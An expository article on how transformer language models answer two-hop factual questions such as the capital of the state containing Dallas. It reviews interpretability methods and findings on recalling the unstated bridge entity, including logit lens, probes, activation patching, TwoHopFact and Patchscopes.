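# How Language Models Recall Unstated Intermediate Facts in Two-Hop Questions

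## Two-hop questions and how a model recalls a single fact

Answering a two-hop question requires chaining two facts, but the question names only the starting point and the two relations. An example is "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin, but the word "Texas" is not in the question. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, can answer "Austin" without writing "Texas" first.

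In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) write each fact as an entity, a relation and a second entity. Two facts form a chain when the first ends with the entity that begins the second, as in (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3). In the example, e1 is Dallas, r1 is "state containing", e2 is Texas, r2 is "capital" and e3 is Austin. Each relation works as a function with a single value, so the answer to the whole question is r2(r1(e1)). Texas, the unstated entity in the middle, is called the bridge entity. The phrase "the state containing Dallas" refers to Texas without naming it and is called the descriptive mention. Getting from Dallas to Texas is the first hop, and getting from Texas to Austin is the second. Both hops are latent when the model makes them internally, without writing out an intermediate step before the answer.

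A model might get from Dallas to Austin without recalling Texas. Plenty of text mentions Dallas and Austin together, and a model could learn a link between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" that doesn't involve the state. Yang and colleagues expect a prediction to draw on several routes at once, some as shallow as matching words that often occur together. The difference matters to anyone who wants to correct a model. If an engineer edits the weights so that the model places Dallas in Oklahoma, its answer to the two-hop question should change to Oklahoma City, provided it goes through the state. If it has stored the link from Dallas to Austin as a separate fact, it will still answer Austin. Researchers have since traced the Dallas prompt through a model with an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their estimated effects, but most of the evidence comes from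 simpler tools.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI model from 2019 on which researchers did much of the early work, has 48 of them. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. A layer does not replace the hidden state that it receives. It adds to it:

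h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here h(i, ℓ) is the hidden state of token i after layer ℓ, and a and m are the contributions of the layer's attention and MLP. The residual stream is the sequence of hidden states at one position, from the first layer to the last.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. For every position, each head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, then copies in a weighted mixture of their information. No position can use information from a later one, so in the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the hidden states at "state" cannot depend on "Dallas". The model could first represent Texas at the token "Dallas", where information from "capital" is also available.

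The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) explains its role in recall with an idealised example, the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head first carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". There, the MLP's first weight matrix responds to the two names together, a nonlinear function suppresses stray weak responses, and the second matrix adds what training has associated with that pair of names, such as basketball or the Chicago Bulls, to the residual stream. The fact is stored in the weights, and the pair of names triggers its recall. Real models spread this process over many neurons, so we should not expect to find one neuron per athlete.

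After the last layer, the output layer turns the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2), and the scores become probabilities for the next token. Any information about Texas that the model computes at the position of "Dallas" can affect the answer only if attention carries it, or something derived from it, to the final position by the last layer.

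### Three ways to examine a hidden state

A vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, applies the output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as though the model had stopped there. If "Texas" ranks near the top at the position of "Dallas" in some middle layer, the state contains information that points to Texas. The method needs no training, and its results are easy to read. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), its weakness is that middle layers may encode information in a form that doesn't match the output layer. A low rank for "Texas" is therefore poor evidence that this information is absent, especially in early layers. A refinement called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, but researchers fit that correction to reproduce the model's final output, so the results tend to skip the intermediate steps that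 studies of two-hop questions are meant to find.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to predict a label, such as which US state a prompt describes. It can detect information that the output layer would miss. But given enough hidden states from prompts about Dallas, Houston and Oakland, a probe could learn which city belongs to which state even if the model never worked out the state itself. As a safeguard, Barez and colleagues describe training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and seeing how much worse it does. If it does nearly as well, its success on the real labels is weak evidence that the model represents the state. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, since the probe may be too simple for the form in which the model holds the information.

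Both methods show at most that an entity is decodable, meaning that a method can read it from a hidden state, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests for use by changing the hidden state. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy a hidden state from one run into the same place in the other, and let the computation continue. For example, they might replace the hidden state at "Dallas" with the one at "Oakland" from a prompt about the state containing Oakland. If the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, something in the copied hidden state controls the answer. That something might not be California, because the copied vector also carries Oakland, and the answer would change in the same way in a model that went directly from city to capital. If the answer doesn't change, the model may still use the information, because models often hold the same information in more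 than one place, and changing one copy may not change the output.

### The standard account of recalling one fact

The usual account of how a model recalls a single fact has partly held up. It dates from 2022 and 2023 and is based on two GPT models that were already old or small at the time.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where the recall happens. For example, GPT-2 XL completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In a clean run, they recorded every hidden state. In a corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes the right answer much less likely. They then repeated the corrupted run many times, each time restoring a single clean hidden state at one position and one layer. They measured how much that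 state matters by how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered compared with the corrupted run.

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Late layers at the final position were important, as expected, because the output layer takes its input there. More surprisingly, the middle layers were also important at the last token of the subject (the entity that the fact is about). Restoring one hidden state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored the MLP and attention contributions separately, the effect at this site peaked at 6.6 points for the MLP and 1.6 for attention. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output its memorised properties, which attention in higher layers then copies to the final token. To test this, they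 rewrote the weights of a single MLP to insert a false fact, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris, and the edits worked well.

The success of those edits does not show that the model stored the facts in the layers that were edited. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and found almost no relation between where causal tracing placed each fact and where an edit succeeded. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to only 94.8%. Causal tracing placed many facts well outside the layers that the editing methods target, yet edits to those facts still worked. Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing may still be a fair guide to where information about the answer is located during a run.

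In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the information travels, whereas Meng and colleagues had studied where it is. They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-J and the 48-layer GPT-2, and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. Geva, Bastings and colleagues describe recall in three steps.

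1. Early MLPs enrich the hidden state at the subject's last token with many attributes of the subject.
2. The relation reaches the final token.
3. Attention at the final token extracts the one attribute that the relation calls for.

The evidence for enrichment comes from projecting the hidden state at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary. Geva and colleagues took the 50 highest-ranked tokens and counted how many also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rises through the layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the list at layer 40 of GPT-2 includes Marvel, Avenger and Stark. Cancelling the early MLPs at the subject's last token cut the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention there cut it by less than 30%.

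To find the order of the other two steps, they blocked the final position from attending to chosen earlier positions over a window of neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45% at earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject.

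In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, attention extracted the answer, meaning that at least one layer's attention update to the final position had the eventual answer as its top-ranked token. MLP updates did the same in 31.3%. Just before extraction, the answer ranked on average only about 1,000th in the projection of the subject's hidden state, so attention selects a particular attribute rather than passing on the top-ranked one. This matters when looking for a bridge entity by projection, because the model can extract an attribute that ranks far down the list. In about 30% of these extractions in GPT-2, at least one attention head also encoded the link from subject to answer in its own weights, so MLPs are not the only place where facts are stored.

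Later work has found that the roles of attention and MLPs in recall depend on the model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran similar experiments on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models matched the earlier findings, with early MLPs contributing most at the subject's last token. In models built on Alibaba's Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributed more than the MLPs did. Restoring clean states pointed to early attention in these models, but severing attention in those layers barely reduced the effect. The two lines of evidence agreed only after Choe and colleagues switched to zeroing out each component's output. They used 100 facts, and the four models they describe in most detail have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. The broad outline, in which the subject's last token gathers attributes and the final token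 draws on them, is safer than any claim about which component holds the facts.

### Knowing both facts and missing the combination

The single-fact account fits the first hop of the Dallas question, because "Dallas" is a named subject and Texas is the sort of attribute that early layers would enrich it with. The subject of the second hop is Texas, but the prompt contains no "Texas" token to enrich, so it is not at all obvious that the same mechanism can work again.

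Models sometimes fail two-hop questions even when they get both single facts right. Press and colleagues, who tested GPT-3 models in 2022 on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge, called this failure the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) takes the cases where a model gets both e2 from e1 and e3 from e2, and measures the share in which it still gets e3 wrong when given only e1. If a model gets both facts right in 100 cases and answers 60 of the combined questions correctly, the gap is 40%.

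Their own measurements cover models from 2024 and early 2025. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks. Pooled over four tasks, it fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% for the largest (405 billion), but there was no improvement from the 70-billion model to the instruction-tuned 405-billion model. Only two of the four tasks chain facts about the world (the capital of the country where a park lies, and the birth year of a book's author). The other two involve arithmetic and the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, so the pooled figures don't measure factual recall alone.

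Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did better. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Khandelwal and Pavlick decline to say why, since o4-mini is proprietary, but a model that can write "Texas" in its working no longer has to make the hops latently. For a model that answers at once, the gap shows that knowing two facts is not enough to combine them. It doesn't show where the attempt fails, because a model that never reached Texas can give the same wrong answer as one that reached Texas and got no further.

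## Measuring whether the bridge entity is recalled

To find out which hop fails, researchers have to look for the bridge entity inside the model before it answers. Yang and colleagues designed one measurement for each hop, and neither depends on whether the final answer is right. They wanted to detect a route through the bridge entity even when other routes influence the output more. Their running example is the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The song "Superstition" is e1, its singer, Stevie Wonder, is the bridge entity e2, and his mother, Lula, is e3.

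### Prompts and models

The prompts come from TwoHopFact, a dataset that Yang and colleagues built from the public database Wikidata. It contains 45,595 two-hop prompts, each paired with a one-hop prompt that names the bridge entity ("The mother of Stevie Wonder is"). The two-hop prompts cover 52 types of fact composition, such as "mother of song's singer" and "stock exchange of video game's developer". The types vary a lot in size, with 3,761 prompts about the country where a game's developer has its headquarters and 31 about the spouse of an organisation's chief executive.

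The researchers chose entities with many reference links in Wikidata so that a model would be likely to know the facts. They did not check whether it did, so a prompt can fail the first-hop test because the model never learned, for example, who sang a particular song. They also wrote only one template for each relation, so the result for any one type of prompt partly depends on how its template is worded.

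Yang and colleagues tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, a model Meta released in 2023, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). They number the 7B model's 32 layers from 0 to 31.

### The entity recall score

The measure for the first hop is a vocabulary projection at one position:

EntRec(ℓ) = log softmax( LayerNorm(h(i, ℓ)) W )[t]

- h(i, ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ at position i, the last token of the descriptive mention "the singer of 'Superstition'". This is the first position at which the model has the whole description available.
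- LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model normally applies just before its output layer.
- W is the output layer's matrix, and softmax turns the scores that it produces into probabilities.
- t is the first token of the bridge entity's name, so [t] picks out the probability of, say, "Stevie".

A log probability is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means stronger recall. At the last layer, the score is essentially the model's log probability that "Stevie" comes right after "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'".

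A single score is hard to interpret, because a common first name will score higher than a rare one in almost any prompt. Yang and colleagues therefore compare the score for the same name, at the same layer, between the original prompt and one whose description no longer refers to Stevie Wonder. They change the description in one of two ways. An entity swap replaces the song, giving "the singer of 'Thriller'". A relation swap keeps the song but replaces the relation, giving "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The prompt passes if the score for "Stevie" is higher in the original.

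As an invented example, suppose the score for "Stevie" at layer 20 is −6.2 in the original prompt, −8.9 after the entity swap and −6.9 after the relation swap. The original score is higher than both, so the prompt passes both tests. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.2%, 0.014% and 0.1%. The original probability is about fifteen times the one after the entity swap but only about twice the one after the relation swap, yet each comparison counts as one pass. If the score after the relation swap had been −6.1, the prompt would have failed that test.

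Over the whole dataset, the 7B model's pass rate for entity swaps rises through the layers to a peak of 0.71 at layer 31. The pass rate for relation swaps is noisier and peaks at 0.63 at layer 20. If the score were unrelated to the description, about half the prompts would pass. As a rough guide, if some prompts always passed and the rest passed half the time, a rate of 0.71 would mean that 42% of prompts always pass, and 0.63 would mean 26%.

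The higher peak is at layer 31, the last layer, so no later computation can use the hidden state there to find Stevie Wonder's mother. A high score there means the model is more likely to write "Stevie" next, perhaps in an aside ("the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder, ..."). The peak at layer 20 leaves 11 layers in which the model could still carry out a second hop.

### Testing the second hop

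If the model reaches the answer through Stevie Wonder, it should complete the two-hop prompt much as it completes "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Yang and colleagues measure the resemblance with a consistency score. Let p2 be the model's probabilities for the next token after the two-hop prompt, and p1 its probabilities after the one-hop prompt. Then:

Consistency = −½ H(p2, p1) − ½ H(p1, p2), where H(q, p) = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

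The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. H is the cross-entropy, which is large when tokens that are likely under p are unlikely under q. The minus signs make a higher score mean a closer match. Because the score averages the two orders, swapping the prompts does not change it.

The formula does not include the correct answer. A model may be wrong about who Stevie Wonder's mother is, and if it uses Stevie Wonder as the bridge entity, it should give the same wrong name for both prompts. An accuracy measure would count that as a failure. The score reflects confidence as well as agreement, since two identical distributions score higher when both are confident than when both are uncertain.

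To check the score, Yang and colleagues added hints to the prompt for the 7B model. Telling the model who sang "Superstition" raised consistency well above its level with the two-hop prompt alone. Consistency was lower on average when the hints also gave the mother's name, which the model could copy, than when the model had to recall the name. The researchers take this as indirect evidence that the score reflects the model's use of its own knowledge about the singer.

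The second-hop test is an intervention. Yang and colleagues compute the gradient of the entity recall score, which is the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises the score fastest. They then nudge the hidden state that way:

h′ = h + α ∇EntRec(h)

Here α sets the size of the nudge. The model computes the remaining layers from h′, and the derivative of the consistency score at α = 0 gives the effect of a very small nudge. A positive derivative, however small, counts as a pass. It means pushing the state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" towards "Stevie" makes the completion more like the one the model gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder.

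A model with random weights passed half the time, which confirms that chance is 0.5 for this test. The 7B model was above chance in the middle and late layers, again peaking very late, at 0.64 in layer 30. From layer 30, the nudge can reach the final position only through the attention of layer 31, which leaves one attention step and one MLP for the second hop.

Yang and colleagues then counted the prompts that passed both tests at the same layer. For the 7B model, the share peaked at 46% with entity swaps and 38% with relation swaps. They summarize this as about 40%, compared with the 25% expected if each test were an independent coin toss.

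That baseline is too low to support the conclusion that the hops work together. If the two tests were independent, the joint rate would be the product of the separate rates. For entity swaps, 0.71 × 0.64 is 0.45, almost exactly the observed rate, and for relation swaps, 0.63 × 0.64 is 0.40. These products are approximate because the peaks come from different layers, but the joint rate seems to add very little to the two separate ones.

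Results vary widely between types of fact composition, which the averages don't show. Yang and colleagues report strong evidence for both hops in up to 23% of types, and they describe the pathway as occurring in more than 80% of cases in those types. However, the 23% figure can include types in which as few as 64% of prompts pass both tests, because the cutoff is 0.8 squared.

### Why only the first hop improved with size

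| Peak pass rate across layers | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, entity swap | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| First hop, relation swap | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Second hop | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Nearly all of the first-hop improvement comes between 13B and 70B. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of types with a peak pass rate above 0.8 rose from 18 to 34 for entity swaps and from 21 to 38 for relation swaps, but fell from 10 to 5 for the second hop. The joint rate did not grow with model size under entity swaps, but rose from 0.38 to 0.43 under relation swaps.

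Larger models probably do better on the first hop partly because they know more facts. The first hop requires recalling a single fact about a named subject, and TwoHopFact includes facts that the smaller models may not know, so extra knowledge alone should raise the first-hop rate. The second hop, by contrast, starts from something the model has just computed.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the flat second-hop result may reflect a limit of the architecture or of pretraining. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) argues more specifically that the second hop begins only in later layers, which may not hold the fact it needs. Feeding hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones gave the right answer, for at least one choice of layers, on 32% to 66% of failed prompts, depending on the model and the token. On this account, a larger model holds more facts, but not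 necessarily in layers late enough for the second hop to use them.

Two-hop performance may also depend on what the model saw in training. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) found that models that had memorised single facts almost perfectly still answered two-hop questions at chance level. Larger models had the same problem, so the researchers attribute the failure to pretraining rather than a lack of capacity.

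The test itself may partly explain the flat line. It pushes slightly at a single layer, and a model with more layers may spread the information across several. If a large model already represents Stevie Wonder strongly, a further push towards his name may not bring its answer any closer to the one-hop answer. Behavioural results also give some reason for caution, because Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the compositionality gap did narrow with size in Llama 3, at least up to 70 billion parameters.

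### From a higher score to a recalled entity

Even the first-hop result depends on several assumptions about what the score measures. The score covers only the first token of a name, which may not identify the entity. "Stevie" could begin Stevie Wonder or Stevie Nicks, and some names in the dataset have even less specific first tokens. One prompt describes the novel with Shere Khan as its main character, so the bridge entity is *The Jungle Book*, whose first token is "The". A rise in the probability of "The" is almost no evidence of which book the model has recalled.

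*Silent Dissent* (2026), a later study of AI agents that give in to a majority, reduces this problem. It uses the first token of each content word in a name, leaves out words such as "University" and "Republic", and drops tokens that two entities in the same item share. It also subtracts the result for an unrelated control entity. Yang and colleagues had no control entity in their main test, but they compared the same token across two prompts, which removes the advantage of common words.

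That comparison also answers part of the usual complaint about vocabulary projections, because a constant preference for "Stevie" would affect both prompts equally and largely cancel out. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that projections from intermediate layers systematically favour some tokens. In most layers of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the average prediction was 4 to 5 bits away from that of the final layer. For comparison, the final predictions of the smallest and largest models tested from another family, Pythia, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

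Cancelling the bias does not help where an early layer represents Stevie Wonder in a form that the output layer cannot decode. A newer method, the Jacobian lens, is meant to correct for this (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). It estimates how a small change at each layer affects the model's present and later outputs, averaged over 1,000 prompts, and uses that estimate to translate the hidden state before projecting it. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared the Jacobian lens with the ordinary projection in the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B, on questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. At the city's name, the state first appeared among the top five words at a median of layer 7 with the Jacobian lens and layer 22 with the ordinary projection. Low pass rates in LLaMA-2's early layers are therefore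 weak evidence that recall happens late.

The second-hop test may suffer more from this problem, because the gradient of the entity recall score lies largely along the output layer's direction for "Stevie". Zahedi and colleagues tried replacing one state or country with another at the city's name, for example Texas with California. Edits along the output layer's directions produced the new capital for 38% of US pairs and 25% of pairs from other countries, while edits along the Jacobian lens's directions did so for 92% and 98%. These edits were much larger than the tiny change made in LLaMA-2 and were made on a different model, but the results suggest that the 60% figure understates how often the bridge entity affects the answer. Yang and colleagues describe their results as a possible lower bound, since they follow one pathway through one layer at a time.

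A baseline of 0.5 is right for entity swaps, because Yang and colleagues draw the replacement at random from prompts of the same type. If the song had no effect on the score for "Stevie", the original prompt would produce the higher score half the time. The baseline may be wrong for relation swaps, where they wrote the replacements by hand. Many of these are negations, such as "the country which does not have Zagreb as its capital". Such wording could raise or lower the scores of all country names for reasons unrelated to recall. It could also hide recall that did occur, since a model that links Zagreb with Croatia may still give "Croatia" a high score after reading the negated version.

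The most serious problem is that the score can rise even when the model has not correctly identified the singer. In the invented example, the original prompt passed although "Stevie" had a probability of only 0.2%, and other singers' names could have ranked far above it. A prompt can even pass both swaps without the model identifying anyone. Suppose the word "Superstition" makes "Stevie" more likely because the two often occur together, and the word "singer" makes every well-known singer's name more likely. The original prompt contains both words and each swap removes one, so the score falls each time, whether or not the model has identified who sang the song.

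Yang and colleagues supported the score with a control experiment. They put a comma after the description, as in "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition',", where a natural continuation is the singer's name. They nudged the hidden state at the end of the description to raise the entity recall score, and checked whether the name's first token became more likely after the comma. In most middle and late layers of the 7B model, this happened more often than chance. The score is therefore connected to what the model writes two tokens later.

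This check is useful but limited. Yang and colleagues ran it only on the 7B model, and they left out descriptions ending in a quotation mark or certain other punctuation, which excludes the "Superstition" example. The control also measures the same first token that it nudges the hidden state towards. Pushing a hidden state towards "Stevie" could make the model more likely to write "Stevie" without activating any other information about Stevie Wonder. Better evidence that the model identifies him would be that it favours him over other singers, and that replacing him with another singer at that position changes which mother the model names.

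## How a description comes to stand for an entity

Someone who knows the song can treat "the singer of 'Superstition'" as another name for Stevie Wonder. Saying that a model resolves the phrase in this way could mean any of three things:

- The hidden state at the end of the phrase carries clues about Stevie Wonder. It may encode that the phrase refers to an American musician, or make "Stevie" a little likelier than it would be after another song title.
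- The name is decodable from the state. Some method reads "Stevie Wonder" from it, rather than the name of another singer.
- The state does the work that the name would do. A model that recalls Lula after reading "the mother of Stevie Wonder" can also recall her from this state.

The entity recall score is indirect evidence that a description stands for an entity. The description does so only if the model can use the resulting hidden state as it would use the entity's name. Even if the name can be decoded from the state, it may appear too late for the model to use in the second hop. A state may also lead the model to Lula, Stevie Wonder's mother, even though projecting that state onto the vocabulary shows no sign of "Stevie".

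### Why word order matters

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the wording of a question limits where the model can resolve the description. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", both relations come before the song. At the last token of "Superstition", the model has enough information to identify the singer, and even his mother. It may therefore have to recognise the song, find the singer and start on the second hop at a single position, in one pass through the layers.

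In the opposite order, "Superstition's singer's mother is", the model has not yet read that the question is about a singer when it processes "Superstition". It can resolve the description at "singer" at the earliest, where attention can fetch the singer from the enriched state of the song, much as the final token does when a model recalls a single fact. The second relation comes later, at "mother". Each hop has its own word, but if attention fetches the singer at layer 15, only the layers above 15 can use the result, even at later words.

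"Stevie" may well be decodable from the hidden state at "Superstition" because the singer is one of the song's best-known attributes. That would not mean that the model has resolved "Superstition's singer", since this hidden state cannot depend on "singer", which comes later. Replacing "singer" with "plagiarist" would therefore leave the state unchanged, so the relation swap that Yang and colleagues used would produce a tie there for every prompt.

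Researchers can give a model the same text twice so that it can take later context into account. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) repeats each sentence and examines the hidden state at the second mention of the entity, because by then the model has read everything that followed the first mention.

### How the pieces of a name become one entity

Names pose the same problem on a smaller scale. After "Space", a model cannot yet recall facts about the Space Needle, because the next word might be "Station" or "Jam". Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, point out that a model does not always need the full name. After "The Eiff", it may already have enough information to recall facts about the Eiffel Tower.

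Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the token at the current position and its neighbours. They tested the probes on prompts about named subjects that the models completed correctly (5,063 for Llama-2-7B). At most positions, the probes could identify the current and preceding tokens well into the network. At the last token of a subject's name, accuracy for both dropped sharply in the early layers. Multi-token words showed the same pattern. The researchers call this token erasure and suggest that the model overwrites, for example, "Star" and "Wars" as it forms a representation of *Star Wars*.

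A drop in a probe's accuracy could also mean that the information has changed form. Erasure is an unreliable sign of a name in any case. When the researchers used it to find meaningful units in Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences they found in Llama-2-7B were multi-token words or names, but only 5% were in Llama-3-8B. They also missed nearly all such words and names in the text.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to find out how the pieces combine. They split words that Llama-2-7B normally reads as one token, for example "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or". In some pairs, the model rebuilt one word well and the other badly. Copying one early layer's attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run moved the late hidden state towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap. In pairs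 that shared their first piece, copying the attention output closed only 1%, while copying the MLP's output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings a signal from the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current piece.

The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models Busigin and Pinter tested. It spanned one to ten layers, depending mainly on how the model encodes position. But their method compares each word with a single-token version of it, so they could not test ordinary multi-token names. Models may never combine the tokens of some words in this way. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that 23% of multi-token words could not be decoded from the last token at any layer.

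The best evidence on whole names comes from Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. For each layer, they learned a single vector that prompts a model to write out a name when given the hidden state of its last token. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences for the best-performing model. So the full name can often be recovered from the hidden state even though a linear probe can no longer find its tokens. Frequent names were easier to recover, and frequency mattered more than length.

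When the model had access to the original text, exact matches rose to 93% because it could copy the name. A bridge entity such as Stevie Wonder is never named in the prompt, so the hidden state has to specify him without an earlier "Stevie" for attention to copy from.

Morand and colleagues also applied their method to a description, "The City of Lights iconic landmark", in the 32-layer model Phi-2. At "Lights", the method produced "City of Lights" from layer 6 and "Paris" from layer 26. At "landmark", it produced "Eiffel Tower" only from layer 32, too late for any further step at that position. This is one example, and the model could have learned "City of Lights" as a name because it is a common nickname for Paris.

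### Letting the model describe its own hidden state

A vocabulary projection shows single tokens. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced a way to get a description in words. Their experiment on names works as follows:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", and save the hidden state at the last token after one layer.
2. Prepare a target prompt that invites a description. Theirs begins "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", continues with a similar entry for Samsung and ends with the placeholder "x".
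3. Run the model on the target prompt up to the same layer, and replace the hidden state at "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the model complete the remaining layers and continue the text. If the saved state identifies Diana, the continuation should describe her.

With Vicuna 13B, a model derived from LLaMA, the states from layers 1 to 3 produced descriptions of a country, which fits "Wales". Layer 4 produced a royal title, layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and layer 6 Diana herself. Over these layers, the descriptions reflected words further and further back in the text. With another model, Pythia 12B, the last token of "Alexander the Great" first produced Great Britain, then the Wall Street crash of 1929 (apparently by way of the Great Depression), and did not produce Alexander until layer 5.

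Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the test on the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in a question-answering dataset. In Vicuna, the overlap between the generated descriptions and those on Wikipedia rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. The overlap was much lower for rare entities. The fall in later layers probably comes from the literal "x" in the prompt, not from the model losing track of the entity. From layer 7, the state for "Paris Hilton" produced text such as "Placeholder for a variable or concept". By then, the early layers had already processed the "x", and later tokens could still attend to it.

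For obscure people, the wrong reading may persist. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) estimated what OLMo-3-7B was ready to produce about various entities. For Rolf Thommessen, listed in the dataset as an actor, the top token was the beginning of "whistleblowing", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for work in that area. If a full name can bring up the wrong entity, a description can too.

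A good Patchscopes reading shows that a name can be decoded from the saved state. But the model keeps computing after the replacement, so details such as Diana's marriage may come from the target run instead. Since the method cuts the state off from the rest of the source prompt, whatever identifies Diana must have been in that state.

The same procedure can test whether a description can stand in for a name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the state at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and inserted it at the end of "The current CEO of". They used 46 two-hop questions for which Vicuna 13B knew both facts. The model answered 19.57% of them correctly when run normally and 50% with the insertion. This comparison favors the insertion, because a question counted as solved if any combination of source and target layers worked, whereas the normal run had one attempt. Still,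 for half of the questions, some layer held a state that could take the place of the entity's name. The result does not show whether such a state resembles the one the name itself would produce.

### Relations as linear maps

Once a state identifies the song, getting to the singer might be a simple operation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one linear map per relation can replace the model's computation:

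LRE(s) = βWs + b

LRE stands for linear relational embedding. The input s is a hidden state at the subject's last token, usually from a middle layer, and the output approximates the last-layer state from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix W, averaged over eight example subjects, describes how small changes in s change that final state. The vector b is a constant shift, and β scales up W because W alone underestimates the changes.

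The researchers built maps for 47 relations in GPT-J, using only facts the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same first token as the model for most subjects. They also ran the maps in reverse to calculate what to add to the state for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Such edits often worked, which suggests the model uses the information the maps pick out.

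Linear maps did not fit other relations. For company chief executives, no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched the model in more than 6% of cases, although GPT-J named 69 of the executives correctly. Yet Patchscopes extracted the chief executive from the company's hidden state 47.8% of the time in the same model, on a more lenient measure that counted the name if it appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens. The failure of a linear map is therefore poor evidence that a hidden state does not identify an entity.

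How well a linear map fits a relation seems to depend mostly on the subject. On OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found that a linear map matched the model's answer for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They could largely predict such differences without using the relation, from how strongly the subject's state favoured the answer after the neutral prompt "is known for" (the correlation was 0.74 across 28 relations). In the running example, the state for "Superstition" may well favour its singer in this way, but the relation between a person and their mother was among those that fitted worst.

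A good fit also doesn't mean the model has a separate operation for each relation. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* reports that the maps pick out broad properties that many relations share. Rohweder and colleagues found something similar when they combined the constant part of the map for capitals with the linear part of the map for largest cities. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the combined map produced 12 correct capitals, as many as the original map for capitals. The linear part seems to identify the country, and the constant part the kind of city to name.

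Applying two of these maps in a row doesn't explain a two-hop answer, because the first map ends in a last-layer state that predicts the word "Stevie", while the second needs a middle-layer state that represents Stevie Wonder. Morand and colleagues trained maps from one entity's representation to another's, and after 50 examples they could generate the right country for 74% of landmarks. This result shows that such a step is possible, but it doesn't show that models take it when they answer two-hop questions.

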